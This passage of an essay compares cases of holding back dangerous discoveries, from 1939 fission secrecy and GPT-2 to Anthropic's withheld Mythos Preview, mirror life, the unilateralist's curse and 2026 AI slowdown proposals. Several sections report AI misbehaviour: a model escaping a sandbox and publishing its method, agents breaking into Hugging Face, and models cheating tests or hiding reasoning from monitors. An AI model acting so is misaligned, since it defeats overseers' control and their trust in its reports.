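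She might also persuade other people to refuse, as Wiener hoped to do. If she has ten rivals and convinces one of them, the average delay grows from 2 years to only 2.2. Convincing five of them would double it to 4 years. If only two rivals are left, convincing one adds ten years. The first few people to refuse therefore achieve little by themselves, and most of the delay comes from the last few, who might not have refused without them.

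## What happened when builders held back

In the spring of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded several leading laboratories in Britain and the United States to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. One group in Paris declined, and the agreement collapsed. Other builders have since held back for months or years, and in a few cases we can see roughly what they gained and lost by it.

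### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933. He realised that if a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus and the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that the leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

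The discovery of fission, which Szilard heard about in New York in January 1939, made a chain reaction much more plausible. Nobody knew yet whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted it, and answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

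On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later cable to propose a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the Paris physicists assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay printing them.

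Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on the number of neutrons released per fission, which was still unpublished. Some neutrons always escape or get absorbed, and if fewer than one per fission goes on to split another nucleus, the reaction dies out. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along with it.

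Joliot-Curie declined within a week. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. If others published first, the Paris group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. Papers circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany anyway.

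In February, an American news service reported that a group in Washington had seen neutrons coming from uranium, so the secret already seemed to be out. But those neutrons appeared some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

Columbia then released its papers after a delay of less than a month. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the article set off official research programmes in both countries. The timing supports this conclusion, but German physicists already knew that fission released neutrons and might soon have measured the number themselves. A longer silence would also have slowed the British,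 whose calculations later helped convince the Americans that a bomb was feasible.

Secrecy returned when war began in September 1939, at first only in the countries that were fighting. In February 1940, in the United States, Szilard finished a paper that found a strong possibility of building a nuclear reactor, and he asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

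Two other results were more important. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily, and the moderator must absorb hardly any of them. Anderson and Fermi found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs few enough to work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish their measurement, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication, and his paper came out in 1946.

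In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's process because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and passed sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date, so they would not lose the credit. Within a few weeks the physicists had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without any government involvement.

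Weart thinks the graphite secret may have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940, German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Fermi's figure would have shown them their mistake. Instead, they turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, and never got enough of it.

The historian Mark Walker disputes this. In his account, German army scientists knew from another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, that impurities such as boron could explain the bad result. They decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much, given that a factory in occupied Norway was already producing heavy water. If Walker is right, the secrecy mattered less, though officials might have been more willing to pay for pure graphite if they had known how good Fermi's measurements were. A reactor would also have been only a first step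 toward a bomb, since the Americans had one in December 1942 and still needed two and a half years and enormous factories to make a plutonium bomb.

Withholding Turner's paper probably achieved even less. In July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for explosives.

The silence also revealed that secret work was under way. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium occasionally splits without a neutron hitting it. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and the best-known physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin about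 it. His letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since the previous autumn. But the missing papers had been enough for him to infer correctly that the Americans had a bomb project, though not to work out the graphite figure.

The physicists' secrecy also kept useful results from their allies. Members of the Paris group escaped to England when France fell and continued working with heavy water. The British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Before the war, the Paris and New York groups had learned from each other's papers. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, called this "a kind of collaboration by publication" in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*.

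### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model and its training code. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), this was the first time a major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. Amodei, then at OpenAI, defended the decision by pointing out that the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be changing public debate in a democracy.

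Outsiders already knew most of the method, because GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of earlier work. Sam Bowman of New York University thought the compromise slowed researchers down without making anyone safer in the long term. Others accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard, a founder of Fast.ai, thought OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it badly.

OpenAI chose a staged release, publishing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then other people had copied it.

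In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a full-size copy of GPT-2, using computers that Google lends to researchers, and would release it on 1 July. He thought people needed to see plenty of machine-written text to learn to distrust it. After talking to staff at OpenAI and others, he changed his mind and explained why in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He still didn't consider GPT-2 very dangerous. But he expected someone would eventually build a dangerous AI, and he wanted laboratories to be in the habit of waiting by then. If outsiders released a copy every time a laboratory held something back, laboratories would learn that being careful was pointless. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original, so releasing it would mainly have set a bad precedent.

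On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a full-size copy of GPT-2 that performed about as well as OpenAI's on standard tests. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They argued that since many people could do the same, researchers working on defences should have the model too. OpenAI had therefore kept a model of this size and quality from the public for about six months, and Leahy's decision had not extended the delay.

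OpenAI and its partners used the time to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's output 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the model's text about 95 percent of the time. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never appeared. Their absence after the November release suggests that an immediate release would have done little damage.

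The delay kept the best model of its kind from outside researchers for several months. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, didn't think the delay was particularly useful, because the work was so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent. For several years few companies followed it, and most tested their models, added safeguards and released them. In 2020 Leahy himself helped found EleutherAI, which built open alternatives to OpenAI's next model and let anyone download them.

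### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Jack Clark, who had explained the GPT-2 decision to the public for OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic also announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it, with much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated tool had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

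The model could also write programs to exploit the flaws. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a test on the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic published these results but did not put the model on general sale. It let eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model for defence, and gave more than 40 others access to check important software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. This arrangement does well on Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because the defenders got the model first and could fix many of the flaws with software updates.

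In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers. It planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models as capable as Mythos Preview more widely. In November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Most customers can therefore use the new model, except for certain purposes.

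The defenders' head start was probably short. Around the time of the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that the security reports people produced with AI had suddenly improved, after being obviously wrong or poor months earlier. Hardly anyone had access to Mythos Preview, so other models were presumably responsible. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They may not have been as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but the break-in showed that a second company had machines capable of a serious attack within about three months of the announcement.

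Holding back mainly hurt defenders outside the chosen group, such as small software firms, who had to wait for access while attackers' tools were improving. Withholding the model from customers also didn't make it safe inside the company. During internal use, an early version escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing programs, and reached the internet. It then posted details of its escape method on public websites.

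### Mirror life, from December 2024

Some biologists who fear mirror bacteria have tried to stop much earlier, before anybody can build one. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In February 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists met to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that everybody there thought the idea was cool. The bacteria might reveal something about the origin of life, or serve as factories for drugs that the immune system ignores. That year the foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in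 the mirror*).

No immunologist had attended the meeting. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later began to fear that mirror bacteria could cause unstoppable infections. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might not recognise mirror bacteria. In February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other experts, but none could reassure him.

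A larger group then set out to disprove the danger. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the foundation's 2019 funding. She came to believe the risk was real and was embarrassed not to have seen it herself. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, said he started to feel ill when he saw where much of his work over the last 20 years might lead.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Two of them wrote the following year in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating such bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 more researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

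Unlike Szilard, who wanted to keep the dangerous idea quiet, these biologists publicised theirs. A report on why mirror bacteria would be so deadly may interest someone who wants a weapon, but it was probably too late for secrecy. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes George Church of Harvard warning that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. A RAND strategy reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would also be destabilising, and that openness helps countries trust each other and avoid miscalculation.

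So far the biologists' restraint appears to have held. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to create mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued that July, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but it doesn't ban privately funded work and generally allows computer-only research. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that there is still no binding global ban.

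Holding back is easy for now. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so nobody could have built it since 2024 anyway, and no company has given up a product. The pressure to build it will grow as the parts become available. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It isn't mirror life, but similar techniques might one day help assemble a mirror cell. The Straits Times also cites Amodei's view that an AI more capable than any at the start of 2026 could shorten the wait considerably.

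How much researchers lose by holding back depends on where they stop. Hardly anyone wants to give up individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and already have medical uses. The dispute is about mirror ribosomes, the structures that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Adamala regards them as the natural place to stop, because the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop them because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. He thinks a living mirror organism is far beyond present science.

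Some scientists doubt the danger. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that harm from mirror organisms was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Sceptics also note that certain sugars on the surface of cells already occur in both forms and that immune systems recognise both. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher in London, wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria, using experiments that don't bring anyone closer to making one. If the danger proved smaller than the biologists feared, they could change their minds, as the Asilomar statement allows.

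### What secrecy cost American inventors

Secrecy prevents some of the later work that other people would have built on the secret, and this loss can't be observed directly because the inventions were never made. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimated the loss using American patents from the Second World War.

From July 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret if publication might harm national defence. It issued about 11,200 such orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. The inventor received no patent while the order lasted and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison for revealing the invention. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders. Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government records, excluding those from the atomic bomb project. Of these, 6,353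 had become patents by 1979.

Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so he couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. On average, the secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent from the same field and year. He instead used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. An application from 1940 might stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. For each year, he compared secret patents with others in the same field. If secrecy did no harm, the difference between the two groups should have been about the same for 1940 as for 1945.

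For inventors without a government research contract, however, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after adjusting for field and year. Patents that officials had examined but not made secret showed no such pattern, so the secrecy itself was probably responsible. The 1940 patents lacked citations mainly from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Secrecy apparently delayed a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't make people forget the ideas for good.

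Gross found no such effect for government contractors. They could ask for permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers, which may explain the difference. If so, Breit's practice of passing withheld papers to selected physicists was a good way to reduce the drawbacks of secrecy.

Firms that had received many of the orders were also less likely to keep patenting in the same fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms and firms without government contracts. We can't tell from the patents whether these firms stopped inventing or just kept their inventions to themselves. The chemical company Du Pont is an example of lost sales. About 10 percent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in its product catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

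The secrecy seems to have worked. Gross followed 1,143 new words and word roots that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Until 1945, those from secret patents were no more common than the others, either in the text of other patents or in books Google has scanned. Their use then jumped as the secrecy orders ended. This shows that the inventions stayed out of print, but not whether the enemy learned of them, since a spy would have been unlikely to publish a stolen design.

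### Secrets that nobody hears about

| Case | What people held back | How long | What ended it | Likely benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, spring 1939 | Number of neutrons per fission | Less than a month | The Paris group published | Almost none | Small, because it was so short |
| Fission, from 1940 | Graphite figure, Turner's paper and others | About five years | The end of the war | May have slowed German reactor work | Allies did not learn that graphite works; the silence alerted Flerov |
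| GPT-2 | Full model and training code | Six months until a good copy, nine until OpenAI's release | The Brown copy, then OpenAI's release | Time to study the model and build a detector | Slower outside research |
| Mythos Preview | General access to the model | Since April 2026, now only in part | Anthropic added safeguards | A head start for chosen defenders | Other defenders had to wait |
| Mirror life | The organism itself | Since December 2024 | Still in force | No known attempts to build it | Possible medicines and knowledge |
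| Wartime patents | About 11,200 inventions | Up to five years | A general order in November 1945 | Inventions stayed out of print | Fewer follow-on inventions for several years |

We can't use these cases to calculate how often secrecy works, because we seldom hear about secrets that stay secret. Suppose builders try to keep 100 discoveries secret and succeed with half of them. If historians learn of nine in ten failures but only one in ten successes, they will know of 45 failures and 5 successes, and would conclude that secrecy fails 90 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

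If a builder withholds a harmless machine and no disaster follows, she may believe that her secrecy prevented one. EURISKO's code is unusual because it eventually came out and people could see that it did no harm.

Gross's study largely avoids the problem of unknown successes because he started from lists that officials made during the war, before anyone knew which secrets would last. AI companies could keep similar dated records of what they withhold, including the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret now, and open the records when the danger has passed. Researchers could then check how long each secret lasted, whether anyone else made the same discovery in the meantime, and what defenders did with the extra time.

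## Who should decide

Dated records would help people judge a decision afterwards, but they don't determine who should make it. In the spring of 1939, several laboratories were ready to withhold their fission research, but a group in Paris published, which decided the matter for all of them. Whenever several people know a method and any of them can release it, one person can decide for the rest in the same way.

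### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many people can each take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done this and hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

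A harmful method can be published even if nobody is selfish or careless. Suppose that ten groups know how to build a creative machine, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each group studies the question honestly and has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one group publishes. With 20 groups, that chance rises to about 88 percent. In general, if each of N groups has an independent chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

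Bostrom and colleagues also show where p might come from. Each group's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error, and the group publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, a group publishes only when its error is positive and larger than the harm. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). A single group would then publish about 16 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one group publishes is about 50 percent with four groups and 82 percent with ten. If the harm is three times as large, the chance with ten groups is only about 1 percent, because such large errors are rare. The curse is therefore most likely to occur with moderately harmful methods. Very harmful methods are still riskier than these figures suggest, because people make huge mistakes more often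 than a bell curve implies.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues think that people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They could start by sharing their evidence, but if the method is dangerous, that may mean spreading the method itself. Well-informed people also often still disagree.

Each group could also discount its own optimism. If it is about to publish and nobody else has, the others may have looked at similar evidence and decided not to publish. In one version of the model, a group should publish only if its estimate of the net benefit is above zero by about half a typical error when there are two groups, or by a full typical error when there are four.

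A third remedy is to let the group decide. People keep their own opinions and argue for them but act on the majority's view. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." If they can't hold a vote, perhaps because they don't know who the others are, each can estimate how it would probably go. The table shows how some rules would work with ten groups, if each has a 10 percent chance of judging a harmful method safe and the same chance of judging a good one harmful.

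| Rule | Chance that a harmful method gets out | Chance that a good method stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 65% | Almost zero |
| One chosen group decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 65% |

Requiring everyone's consent reverses the mistake, because the most pessimistic group then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Majority rule's excellent results in the table depend on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty safety test, they will be wrong together, and a vote will be no better than one group's opinion. AI companies' mistakes, like their discoveries, are probably far from independent.

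Deference can also suppress good work. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that they concede that history does not clearly support them.

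They answer first that people may remember the rebels who were right better than the ones who were wrong. Their second answer is that earlier societies discouraged independent thought so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction, whereas scientists now win prizes for originality. This is plausible for science, but much less so for an employee whose company can sue her. A more important difference between Galileo's case and a dangerous method is that if he had been wrong, other astronomers could have shown it, and his book would have done little harm.

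The outcome in Ellsberg's case depends on who gets a vote. The people with access to the papers might have voted to keep them secret, while the American public might have voted to read them. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who thought the project wrong and so never developed the ability. Under that rule, a researcher who refused to learn how to build creative machines would have no say in what happened to the machines, and neither would the millions of people they affect.

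### Publication cannot be undone

A group that keeps a method secret can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. After White_Flame posted EURISKO's code, for instance, deleting the page would not have removed the copies on other people's computers.

This gives a builder a reason to wait even if she thinks that publishing is probably right. Suppose she sees a 10 percent chance of serious harm and could find out for certain with a year of study. Waiting would prevent the harm if the method is unsafe, but the public would lose a year of benefits if it is safe. On average, waiting is better if the harm would be more than nine times as large as a year's benefits, because 10 percent of the harm then outweighs 90 percent of the benefits.

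Waiting can also do permanent harm, since nobody can bring back a patient who died during that year. And a single publication, in any year, would end the secrecy for good. If each of the ten groups had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly publishing each year, the method would have only a 4 percent chance of staying secret for three years. The real chance is higher, because a group that has thought carefully about the decision once is unlikely to reconsider it from scratch. But staff and owners change, and any of their successors could publish.

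Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, found out how hard it is to reverse such a decision. In 1939 he realised that uranium might be used to make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on one. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. By the time he left the Manhattan Project, the American effort that absorbed the British one, the work could continue without him. He left because he thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

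An individual builder may know more about her machine than anyone else and can act at once, but nobody checks her reasoning. The lack of a check matters less if she decides to stay silent and others know the method, because they can still publish it themselves. If she alone knows it, or if she wants to publish, she has good reason to consult other people first.

### Asilomar and the profession

Biologists made the best-known attempt to decide as a profession. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA, by joining DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and make people ill. In April 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford brought together a small group that included James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. That July the group published a letter asking all researchers to pause certain experiments.

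According to Time's *Doomsday*, the pause covered the work they considered most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more poisonous or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says everyone observed it. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and reporters, to decide whether to resume.

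Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. For experiments with minimal risk, the main requirements included laboratory coats and a ban on eating, drinking and smoking. Low-risk work also required safety cabinets for anything likely to produce a spray, and moderate-risk work required gloves and laboratories with lowered air pressure, so that air would flow in and not out. For the most dangerous permitted experiments, researchers had to work behind air locks and shower whenever they left.

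The scientists also planned to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They expected these to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and agreed to give improved versions to any interested researcher. Some experiments still had to wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, those with genes for toxins, and those with cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. The precautions were to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more.

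The agreement held partly because the biologists had little to lose by waiting. The technique had no practical uses yet, so nobody lost customers, and few careers depend on seven months. The biologists could also use the time to breed weaker bacteria and test whether these survived outside the laboratory. AI companies have much more to lose from a pause, and the escapes of 2026 showed that they have no barrier that works as well. Asilomar is also an imperfect model of who should decide. The scientists had the relevant knowledge, but they were judging their own research on behalf of people who would share the risk and had not chosen them.

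### The companies' proposals of 2026

A few companies employ most of the people who know how to build the strongest creative machines, so an agreement among them could achieve a lot for now. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them signed. They feared that AI would soon do AI research by itself and improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress, though they didn't ask for a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

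OpenAI and Anthropic supported the petition asking the US government to set up a mechanism to regulate the pace of AI development. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous, although the chief scientist of his own AI laboratory had signed the petition.

On 12 September Amodei, who still wanted to build AI, proposed three steps for slowing its development. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They would report incidents and check both the company's finished models and how it trains them, much as some bank regulators place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to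 the rate of unchecked progress. He expected some of these agreements to need government help for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies. He did not ask companies to stop training models in any of these steps.

Two rivals backed Amodei within hours. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right," according to The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026). Altman's support meant more because he promised to act. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call for* notes that Musk also had a business reason to be friendly, as Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres.

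The evaluators have since had less access than promised. Mowshowitz observes that companies have shown them some, but not all, of what an employee can see, to protect their intellectual property. This problem will be hard to solve, because someone who sees enough to judge how a company trains its machine also learns a good deal about how to build one.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that no company would cross until researchers could monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a new way of detecting bad behaviour that doesn't depend on reading a model's written reasoning. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of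 OpenAI's code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and GPT-4's to a choice among 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, or about two continuations, but he doesn't know what they would be. He didn't propose that range as the limit, or say what the first limit should be.

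A common limit would directly remedy the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company could no longer go ahead on its own judgement. Altman endorsed the idea. But perplexity alone would make a poor rule, because companies use different test data and can make a model more capable after its initial training without changing the perplexity they measured then. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

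Agreements between powerful companies also carry risks. Bostrom and colleagues point out in their 2013 draft that society may be better off if some groups find it hard to cooperate, such as mafia bosses running a cartel. AI companies that met to agree on a slowdown for safety might also use the meetings to keep out newcomers or keep prices high. Some critics of the July petition suspected established companies of trying to change the rules because they had fallen behind.

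Some employees think the companies' plans are too weak. On 24 November Axios reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some thought researchers could fix the problems with unreleased models, while others wanted training to stop. They worried that rewarding models for passing tests teaches them to cheat, and that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree.

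The companies were also considering whether to keep future models for internal use. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The escape of Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face both support this. But the statement also helps the case of employees who want training to stop, because if a model can do serious harm before release, the last safe moment to stop may be before training. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that it delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve its security.

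### Governments

A government can force an unwilling company to wait, and an elected one can claim to speak for people outside the industry. So far the US government has mostly left the decision to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development.

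Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day not to "stifle" AI, while Amodei called it only "a start". In November Amodei went further and proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the Democrats' victories in that month's elections made such a law more likely, but that Trump opposes broad restrictions.

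Other governments' responses have been modest too. In September the White House began setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't oblige either to slow down. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on matters such as human oversight and independent checks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI.

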